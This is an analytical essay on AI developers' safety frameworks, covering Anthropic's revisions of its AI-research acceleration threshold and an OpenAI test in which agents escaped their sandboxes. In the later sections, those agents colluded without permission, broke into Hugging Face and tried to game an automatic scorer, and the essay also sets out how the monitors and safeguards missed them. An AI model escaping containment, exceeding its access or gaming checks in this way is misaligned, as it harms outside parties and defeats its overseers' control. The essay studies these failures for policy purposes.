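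METR suggested a middle course in 2023. Its clause would have kept the promise to stop as the normal rule, with an exception for dangerous competition that required the developer to admit its work was no longer safe. Version 3.0 adopts part of this idea, since Anthropic must acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. But it drops the normal rule, so Anthropic has to delay only if it has evidence about its competitors, whereas METR's clause would have required it to show that an exception applied before it continued.

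Some critics, including the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, doubt that any version of the policy would be enough. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he argues that a company can be the best available and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". He thinks Anthropic's approach looks good if AI safety mainly requires competence and care, and grim if the problems are harder than that. On this view, the rewrite matters less than the technical problems, which a company can't solve by making promises.

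Both sides can cite the events of late 2026. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in safeguards was no longer enough and that companies had to slow the improvement of their models. On 30 November he disclosed that Anthropic had acted on this by postponing pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

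These were real sacrifices, and Anthropic made them for the kind of reason the old promise had covered. They are good evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic rewrote the policy so it would never have to stop. They are weaker evidence that the new policy works, because Amodei presented them as voluntary actions that he hoped to formalise over time. Like the restriction of Mythos Preview, they depended on what the company's leaders thought at the time, and those leaders could reverse them without amending the policy.

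The rewrite also makes Anthropic's lobbying part of its safety policy, because its strictest standards will apply only if governments or the rest of the industry adopt them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the October Roadmap includes a plan for policies on the speed of AI research. Amodei's November essay proposed laws requiring risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators inside companies and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. But Mowshowitz judged that a bill Anthropic drafted, which leaked in October, was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei has since argued that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas.

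The change of wording has its most immediate effect under state law. California requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes, whatever that framework contains. While Anthropic's policy promised adequate safeguards as a condition of training and release, the state could have held the company to that promise. The same safeguards are now recommendations that Anthropic has expressly declined to guarantee, so the state has much less to enforce.

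## AI that speeds up AI research

In Anthropic's rewritten policy, the duties to delay and the compulsory external reviews depend on a single threshold, for AI systems that speed up AI research. Such systems could help build better models, which could speed up research further, a process called recursive self-improvement. Although a model that does this may harm nobody directly, all the other threats in the policy could then develop "very quickly", as Anthropic puts it, leaving less time to prepare safeguards.

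Anthropic has worded this threshold in six ways since 2023:

| Version | Wording | What the earlier wording had missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Autonomous replication, with tests based on "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours" | |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Systems that can "significantly advance AI development" | A model can speed up research without being able to survive alone |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Two levels: "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher", and cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | The two abilities call for different protections |
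| 3.0 (February 2026) | "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Research can speed up before a model can do a whole job |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | "double the rate of progress" in overall capabilities, compared with a world without AI's help | Whether the doubling applied to progress or to researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Also double the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much | AI might only be making up for a slowdown elsewhere |

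### From autonomy to research

In the first policy, the warning sign was "autonomous replication and adaptation", a model's ability to copy itself, obtain resources and adapt to obstacles without human help. A model that crossed this threshold would have needed ASL-3 safeguards.

In version 2.0, Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which calls for more testing and faster preparation but does not itself require stronger safeguards. The company explained that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It now thought the abilities it first described were not dangerous enough to need ASL-3.

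The new threshold for AI research addressed a danger inside the company. A model that cannot rent a server or hide from its developers might still be very useful to the people training its successor.

In version 2.1 of its framework, Anthropic separated models that could replace a junior researcher from models that could transform the pace of progress. Version 2.2 kept both levels. The lower level required ASL-3 security and an "affirmative case", a written argument that identified the main risks from misaligned models and explained how the company had reduced them. Models at the higher level needed at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop states from stealing the weights, though Anthropic expected that even ASL-4 might be too weak.

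### The lapses of 2024

When Anthropic published version 2.0, it also listed four ways it had fallen short of the letter of its first policy. It had finished a round of tests three days late. It had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with ones it considered better, although the policy arguably required a formal amendment first. Some tests lacked basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. And it had not designed the tests in one area to establish the promised sixfold buffer.

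Anthropic then revised the policy accordingly, doubling the interval between rounds of tests to six months. It stopped naming specific tests and instead required staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, so they could change the tests without asking the board. It replaced both the buffer and a rule about spending 1 percent of compute on elicitation with the more general testing requirements that it later applied to Claude Opus 4. It also began to systematically track gaps like the missing elicitation methods.

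These were small lapses, and outsiders learned of them only because Anthropic reported them. Some of the new rules were better, since a fixed list of tests soon becomes outdated. But for the late tests, the substituted tasks and the missing buffer, the company changed the rule so that similar conduct would comply. The missing elicitation methods were the most concerning lapse, because testing without them can make a model look less capable than it is.

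Version 2.0 of Anthropic's safety framework replaced fixed tests with an argument, which changed the basis for the company's claim of safety. In that respect it was a rebuild, although Anthropic kept its promise not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

### Why Anthropic could not confidently rule out Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Under versions 2.1 and 2.2, Anthropic could use the old autonomy tasks to make a simple inability argument. If a model could not do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours, it could not replace a researcher, let alone transform the pace of research. Once models succeed at the tasks, the argument no longer works, and staff have to judge whether a model could do a junior researcher's whole job.

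Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It admitted that such decisions, already difficult for Opus 4.5, required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic's AI research tests had become less useful. According to a thread quoted in *wunan's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, models scored near the maximum on all such tests in one Claude system card. The same card reported that the heaviest users among Anthropic's staff put their own productivity gain at a median of two times and a mean of more than three. The thread's commenters doubted these figures, partly because earlier METR research had found that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

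In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic again relied on a staff survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also drew heavily on other unpublished evidence, including the company's own research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

In its original review of the same section, METR (2026) concluded that the published evidence was inadequate. The survey had too few participants, and its questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More seriously, the report's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the release of Opus 4.6, including its own tests.

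### What the sabotage risk reports added

When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic responded to the uncertainty by promising to publish a "sabotage risk report" for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. These reports assess whether a model might act against its developer in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for instance by corrupting the company's research.

Anthropic had already tried the method in a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the pilot report concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic extended that conclusion to future models within a stated scope, as in a safety case. For Opus 4.6, it gave outside reviewers an unredacted report, and METR (2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly.

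The reports supplied most of what the policy would have required if Opus 4.6 had crossed the lower research threshold. Anthropic already applied ASL-3 security, and a sabotage report served as an affirmative case. The company could therefore take the main precautions without settling whether the model could replace a junior researcher, much as it had with the weapons threshold for Opus 4 in 2025. But it had formally treated that uncertain result as a crossing, whereas in February 2026 it formally ruled the crossing out.

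A sabotage report addresses only half of the problem, because even a perfectly obedient model can speed up AI research so much that no one can make the results safe in time.

### What has to double

Two weeks after the ruling on Opus 4.6, version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework replaced the test of whether a model could do a junior researcher's job with a test of speed, "two years of progress in one." Readers could take this to mean doubling progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified 37 days later, in version 3.1, that it meant progress.

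The two readings differ much more than they seem to. In Anthropic's simple example of normal progress, training compute triples in a year and methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute is multiplied by 9 (3 × 3). Two years of such progress in one year would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9). If training compute still only triples, methods must become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years (3 × 3 × 3). Research on methods must therefore go three times as fast.

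Researchers would have to speed up by more than the research itself, because research also depends on computing power for experiments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and experimental compute matter equally. Output then grows with the square root of labour, so making research three times as fast takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty in the first step of the estimate, Cotra estimates that researchers would need a speed-up of four to nine times. She raises this to about ten times because new ideas become harder to find as research advances.

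If AI doubles researchers' productivity, research on methods in the same model goes about 1.4 times as fast, and a year brings only about 1.2 years of normal progress. A threshold based on productivity would therefore have triggered far earlier. If the staff estimates in the system card were accurate, Anthropic's heaviest users had already reached it.

Measuring progress makes sense because the danger comes from capabilities improving faster than safeguards, and higher productivity matters only if it has that effect. Under version 3.1, models could also meet the threshold by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

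Version 3.4 raised the threshold again. Version 3.1 compared the pace of AI progress with what it would have been without AI's help. If progress would have slowed to half its past rate without AI tools, and the tools brought it back to normal, it would count as doubled. Version 3.4 also requires progress to be twice the fastest pace that Anthropic sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. Anthropic argued that in a case like the one above, the pace might stay constant, so it would not be the start of runaway improvement. The same amendment replaced a condition that the trend "could lead to" more acceleration with one that this "seems likely".

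Anthropic's argument fits its stated aim of detecting recursive self-improvement. But a company in the imagined case would already depend on AI for half its progress, and the pace could double quickly if the slowdown elsewhere ended.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company saw signs that its models' ability to automate research was accelerating. Anthropic did not plan to release an internal model that seemed more powerful than its best public one, but it was not slowing development broadly. It also raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

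The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one leading indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

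METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the models covered, those of 15 July, posed a low catastrophic risk. But it found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". If they had, the public report understated the acceleration of AI research.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical importance for safety, and nobody can measure the pace of progress that precisely. It mattered here because the policy set its threshold at exactly 2. The policy also no longer treated an uncertain result as a crossing. Under version 3.4, the research threshold is met only if Anthropic determines that it is, so an estimate just below 2 was enough to keep the duties from taking effect.

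### METR's measurement of the acceleration

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the larger investigation on which METR based its review. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

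This gave METR much better access than it had for some earlier work. For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on answers and scores from Anthropic, background information on earlier models, and a few tests of its own over ten business days. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication, though it made no redactions.

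The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. METR compared how fast AECI scores had risen since October 2025 with their rate of increase between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
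| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also credible |

The 1.4 figure is the main reason for caution. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, in which case the company has accelerated less than it appears. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

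The index also mostly covers tasks with clear goals and answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it is unclear how far the results apply to more complex work. A model might improve quickly at writing code that passes a test but more slowly at deciding which experiment is worth running. Anthropic's threshold concerns overall progress in capabilities, so a doubling on the index's tasks does not quite prove that the company has met it.

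METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though it thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI assistance alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. That could still satisfy the policy, which requires only that the doubling is plausibly due in substantial part to automation.

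The public has METR's conclusion and Anthropic's benchmark index but little means of testing either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, since publishing a method for accelerating AI research would spread the danger under investigation. But the redacted material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, as Cotra notes.

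Weaker evidence points the same way. Anthropic's staff informally reported working about twelve times as fast with internal models, close to Cotra's estimate of ten, though such reports have the same flaw as the earlier surveys. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that code written per engineer in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times its earlier level, but acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

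Outsiders could easily have missed the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump, at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. The estimate rises from about 1.7 to 1.9 times only when it includes recent internal models. A trigger based on the pace of progress therefore depends on information that the company controls.

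### What meeting the threshold required

In a securities filing in the first week of November, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project, read METR's assessment and concluded that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold in an amended filing on 10 November. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

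The policy's wording allowed this because the threshold covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects. Including expected doublings is one of the better features of the definition, since it lets the company act before the acceleration has fully arrived. It also meant Anthropic did not have to say whether its August finding had been wrong.

Anthropic's models now counted as "highly capable", the status on which compulsory external review and the duties to delay depend. The policy also lists the company's own plans for this threshold, most of which were under way before November:

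| Planned measure | State before the declaration |
|---|---|
| Unconventional "moonshot" research on security | Projects launched by April 2026 |
| Central logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems analyse | Monitoring of internal use, training and evaluations described in the August Risk Report |
| Systematic assessments of alignment | In use, and part of the August report's argument |
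| Internal attacks on safeguards that outperform the bug bounty | Goal declared complete in October 2026 |
| Risk Reports with external review | METR had reviewed two sections of the August report |

A company could not prepare this well after an alarm. But the measures were largely ready because Anthropic had chosen ones it expected to achieve, and it left its stronger protections as recommendations to the industry.

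The older policy, version 2.2, was stricter and required at least ASL-4 security for dramatic acceleration of AI research. If that rule had still applied in November, the company would have had to either meet a standard it had never finished defining or restrict its models.

OpenAI tracks the same danger under the name AI self-improvement. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework rates a model as High if it helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. The Critical level describes full automation of research, or producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI's High level is closer to the productivity reading that Anthropic rejected and should give an earlier warning, but it requires only stronger security. The fivefold speed-up at the Critical level is far beyond Anthropic's doubling, so a company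 could double its pace under OpenAI's rules without triggering any new requirements.

### Better tracking or a later trigger

There is a case that redefining the threshold improved it. The first version concerned models that complete software tasks lasting a few hours, which are useful and common and would have been a poor reason for emergency security. The junior researcher standard was a better test, but it did not cover the possibility, which METR raised in its May review, that AI could substantially accelerate research without fully automating it. The latest wording describes the actual danger, a self-reinforcing increase in the pace of AI progress. Anthropic also explained most of the changes publicly, and it declared the threshold met when it could have cited METR's lower estimates and waited.

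The opposite case rests on the direction and timing of the changes. Version 2.0 removed the automatic safeguards from the autonomy threshold. Version 3.0 dropped the junior researcher level two weeks after Anthropic admitted that it was struggling to rule that level out. Version 3.1 excluded an interpretation of the threshold that the company's heaviest users might already have met. Version 3.4 made the test stricter on 8 July, one week before the date of the models that METR later thought might have crossed the threshold. The aviation rule on cumulative changes is meant for sequences like this, because each change had a reasonable explanation but together they moved the trigger from tasks that take hours to a doubling of the whole company's progress.

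The evidence suggests that the revised definition describes the danger better but is less useful as an early warning. If METR's suspicion about July is right, the declaration came almost four months late. With progress moving twice as fast as before, that delay equals almost eight months at the earlier pace. It probably did little harm, partly because METR was already reviewing the company's work and most of the planned measures were under way, and partly because Anthropic had attached so few requirements to the trigger. Delaying a requirement for security against states would have mattered much more.

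Anthropic could have had both an early warning and an accurate one by keeping the older thresholds for lighter requirements and adding the new one for the strictest. According to the policy, earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards "may be sensible". Version 3.4, still in force when Anthropic made its declaration, contained no such thresholds for AI research.

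## The Hugging Face incident and models that the rules did not fully cover

A capability threshold gives little protection if its safeguards start too late in a model's development. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, agents running on those models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applied its main requirements to release and large-scale internal use, so it required much less during testing, when the attack happened.

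### An attack during a safety test

OpenAI was running the models on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The test ran in a sandbox without direct internet access. OpenAI also switched off many of the safeguards that protect its public products, because a model that refuses to hack will score badly even if it has the skill, and the company needs an accurate score to choose safeguards for release.

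OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes the research model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells to the public. Only a few employees used the research model, which OpenAI had trained to persist with its work and collaborate with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, accounting for roughly 5 percent of the activity according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

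About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes communicated without permission, and 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access in several parts of the company's systems in less than 13 hours. They also used other people's accounts on four other services.

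The conditions of the test made misbehaviour more likely than it would be in ordinary use. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its customers can, and found that agents were more likely to join in as their reasoning grew longer. A framework that treats release as the most dangerous stage is therefore wrong about a test like this one, in which a model has fewer safeguards and more time.

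### The warnings between May and July

OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble several times before the attack.

| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent communicating without permission, and agents using the internet where OpenAI had forbidden it | Did not get the significance across to the leaders who later handled the July incident |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to unauthorised communication during a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
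| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator access to an internal software service, which had then failed | Opened a security incident, then repaired and rebuilt the service |
| 7 July | | Resumed the hacking tests |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by AI agents | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert revealed unusual activity on OpenAI's research systems | Began stopping the tests |
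| 20–21 July | Evidence linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack | Told Hugging Face, then the public |

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Responders had found the unauthorised communication by then, and another team had seen it a month earlier. But OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders responsible for the 5 July response were not aware of the communication's significance. The people who restarted the tests therefore did not know something that others in the company already knew.

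OpenAI's security systems never detected the attack on Hugging Face itself. The alert on 19 July, six days after the main attack had ended, concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI. Forlini (2026) concluded in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring had been inadequate. *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026) reported that Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible when it announced the intrusion. At that time, OpenAI did not know that the model was its own.

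### Why the July repair was too small

On 5 July, OpenAI's staff treated the problem as a fault in their infrastructure. They blocked the weakness that the agents had used to gain administrator access, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the damaged service. These repairs were sensible, but within about a day of the tests resuming, agents had found another way onto the internet, and they were soon communicating again.

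The July repair closed one weakness but left the model, the impossible tasks and the lack of monitoring as they were. The weakness had not caused the agents' behaviour. They were looking for a way round an obstacle, and could look for another when staff closed the first. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model, and found that the model's attempts to probe systems outside its task had increased as training went on, as had serious cases of unauthorised communication. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour because it helped the model to complete its tasks.

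The FDA's software rules require no new submission for a change that only restores a device to its cleared specification. OpenAI acted as though it were making that kind of change. But agents had just taken control of an internal system during a test, which showed that the argument that the test was safe to run no longer held. Under the FDA's approach, OpenAI would have had to make that argument again before restarting.

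OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 describes the plan as covering both concerns raised by employees and automated alerts. After the attack, the company began adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour, which will specify what staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who can stop or restart a run. Such a protocol is meant to catch events like the sighting in late May.

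### Which rules applied to the research model

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework was in force throughout. If a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity, the framework requires OpenAI to apply security controls during development, safeguards against misuse only before external release, and safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". Only a few employees were testing the research model, so even if OpenAI had rated it High, the framework would not clearly have required safeguards against misuse or misalignment.

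In the framework's description of the High level, OpenAI warns that a highly autonomous model might get past sandboxes or monitoring, and so weaken the company's control over every other risk. But the corresponding safeguards start only when the model is used at large scale, and an agent can escape from a sandbox while only a few people are using the model.

Only the Critical level requires safeguards throughout development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that AI safety experts saw the incident as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached that level. OpenAI did not conclude that any model might be Critical until 7 August, and that conclusion was about Astra, a different model.

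The Critical rule can also take effect too late. OpenAI runs hacking tests partly to find out how dangerous a model is, so if the strictest safeguards depend on the result, the first test of a dangerous model takes place without them. It would be safer to treat an untested model as Critical until tests showed otherwise, much as Anthropic's version 2.2 treated an uncertain result as crossing the threshold.

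OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a similar gap. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", models it uses internally that might get around human oversight. The research model fits that description well, but the scope rule doesn't specify which cases it includes.

The frameworks deal with much greater harm than this attack caused. But the agents chose their target based on where they thought they could find something useful for their test, and Forlini points out that a similar attack on a bank or hospital could have had more serious consequences. A company that waits for severe harm before extending its rules to testing will learn little from incidents like this one.

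Lawmakers may repeat the omission. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced on 23 July, citing the incident. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. But developers would have to report dangerous events only if they occurred "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", which would probably exclude the Hugging Face incident. The draft was dated 13 July, before anyone had connected OpenAI's tests to the attack.

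### Where monitoring stopped

OpenAI had been monitoring many of its largest reinforcement learning runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents. It considered these the riskiest activities because they combined its most capable models with tools and access to sensitive systems. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it had not monitored all tool-using training and inference (running a model to produce answers or actions, as in a test). No monitor was reading the agents' reasoning in the tests that led to the attack.

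OpenAI was not using the session monitor it had developed for its long-running model either. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that it had left such safeguards off to test the models' hacking ability.

That explanation is convincing for some safeguards but weak for others. Refusal training and filters that block hacking requests would spoil the test, since the model has to hack to get a score. But OpenAI could have measured the model's full ability and still watched what it did, because a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and alerts staff does not make the assigned task harder. The monitor would interrupt only agents that went beyond the task, and their scores are of little use anyway.

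### The pause and the new monitoring rules

After the attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family by 23 July, but six days later it found and shut down another version. Rules for unreleased models therefore depend on a complete list of them, including experimental versions that hardly anyone uses.

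OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time the company had paused any part of its AI development over safety.

The incident was only one reason for the pause. OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company presented them as part of a broader tightening of standards as its models improved. OpenAI had also found that Astra might be Critical, the level at which its framework called for a halt. Either the incident or this finding could have led to the pause. The new isolation and monitoring rules are easier to trace to the incident, because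 they address the stage at which OpenAI's protections had failed.

The isolation rules are meant to stop an agent from reaching the internet or another internal network by breaking into a single service. They require stronger sandboxes for code that models write and more barriers around high-risk work. OpenAI is also using its own models to look for weaknesses in these barriers.

The monitoring rules cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, they cover every use of the model with tools. The system works in stages:

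1. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. If they find something suspicious, more powerful AI systems examine the model's reasoning, its actions and the whole sequence of events.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of finding a serious concern.
4. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

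The last step reverses the default that applied on 27 June, when on-call staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have needed to show that the alert was a mistake. If OpenAI met both time limits, it would pause the work about an hour after finding a problem. That would have been fast enough to interrupt the attack on Hugging Face, which took most of a day to spread. OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdowns for cases where an hour is too long or nobody answers the alert.

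OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the inference compute being monitored, though the figure varies widely between tasks. If monitored inference made up half of a company's computing, its total use would rise by 10 percent. Broader monitoring takes more compute, so a company has a reason to monitor only what it considers most dangerous. When OpenAI earlier chose what to monitor, it left out these tests.

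The limit based on GPT-5.6 Sol also has a weakness. OpenAI has to estimate whether a new research model is that capable before it finishes testing the model. The research model in the Hugging Face incident was similar to Sol in scale but accounted for most of the attack. The difference may be partly due to how many agents ran on each model, but OpenAI also thinks the research model's persistence mattered. A smaller model with the same persistence might fall below the limit and still cause trouble.

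In October 2026, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI had used in July to monitor its internal agents, and by 18 November the company was monitoring all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that, within days of the disclosure, executives at other AI companies were demanding more detail. OpenAI promised a technical report and asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. Neither took payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and let them speak to staff.

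METR and Redwood's investigation found that the agents had already worked out how to produce passing answers without solving the tasks. Agents most often joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept those answers. These findings improved on OpenAI's first account, which had presented the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions.

The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in connection with the attack. Greenblatt lists the questions that it excluded:

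- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked;
- how far the agents had compromised other systems;
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims.

Almost all the outsiders' data came from 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI chose. That period includes the attack but leaves out nearly every decision by OpenAI's staff that might have prevented it: the handling of the sighting in May, the advice on 27 June and the repair on 5 July. It also leaves out the response to the alert on 19 July. The outsiders learned a great deal about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but they had to rely on OpenAI's explanation of why nobody stopped them.

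One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the LessWrong version of Greenblatt's post, agreed that the limits were surprising but added that OpenAI had been more flexible than the original terms suggested. The company had planned for two days of work at its offices, then invited the investigators back twice to review more data and run more experiments. The commenter wondered whether OpenAI was mainly trying to protect research secrets about the model, which it had by then made inaccessible even to its own employees.

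The secrecy and security concerns are plausible, but they don't explain why the safeguards and repairs were out of scope. METR had set out a more demanding standard weeks earlier. The Decoder reports that METR wanted independent researchers to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. It also wanted investigators to assess whether a company's planned repairs would address the causes. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack met this standard for transcripts and partly for interviews, but the investigators could not assess the repairs.

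### Whether OpenAI's usual safeguards would have prevented the attack

OpenAI claims that the safeguards on its public products "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe". If that is right, the company already had the protection it needed but failed to apply it to an important part of its work. The evidence comes from four kinds of safeguard and is stronger for some than for others.

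OpenAI's filters for dangerous hacking requests would have flagged the models' answers in ExploitGym. This proves little, because hacking is the assigned task in ExploitGym. The filters would have blocked the whole test, and OpenAI does not show that they could distinguish the assigned hacking from an attack on another company.

The software and instructions that surround OpenAI's public models are more relevant, because they tell a model to stay within its task. OpenAI found that this setup could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside its test. If that reduction had applied evenly to the 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would still have taken part. The attack would have been far smaller, but individual agents made some of the most important discoveries, which others then used.

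OpenAI also tried its "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. In preliminary experiments, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record OpenAI tested. This is better evidence of prevention, since the system can block an action or ask a person to approve it. However, the test used recordings of past behaviour, and an agent blocked in real time might have tried something else, as OpenAI's long-running model did when a scanner stopped it.

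The fourth claim is about the monitoring system that OpenAI had in place by late August, which the company says would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors for its retrospective review, so hindsight may explain part of the new system's success. An alert would also have helped only if staff had responded correctly, and the test continued even after the 27 June alert gave them two weeks' notice.

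Together, the results make it likely that the usual safeguards would have greatly reduced the attack or exposed it earlier, but they do not show that the safeguards would have prevented it. No outside investigator has checked the results.

The fault in scope exists whether or not OpenAI is right about its usual safeguards, because even an excellent safeguard does nothing in a test that runs without it. OpenAI's claim matters more for deciding what else it has to repair. If the safeguards work as well as it says, extending them to training and testing would fix most of the problem. If they work less well, OpenAI also needs better safeguards, as well as models that stop when a task is impossible. It has begun rewarding models in training for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

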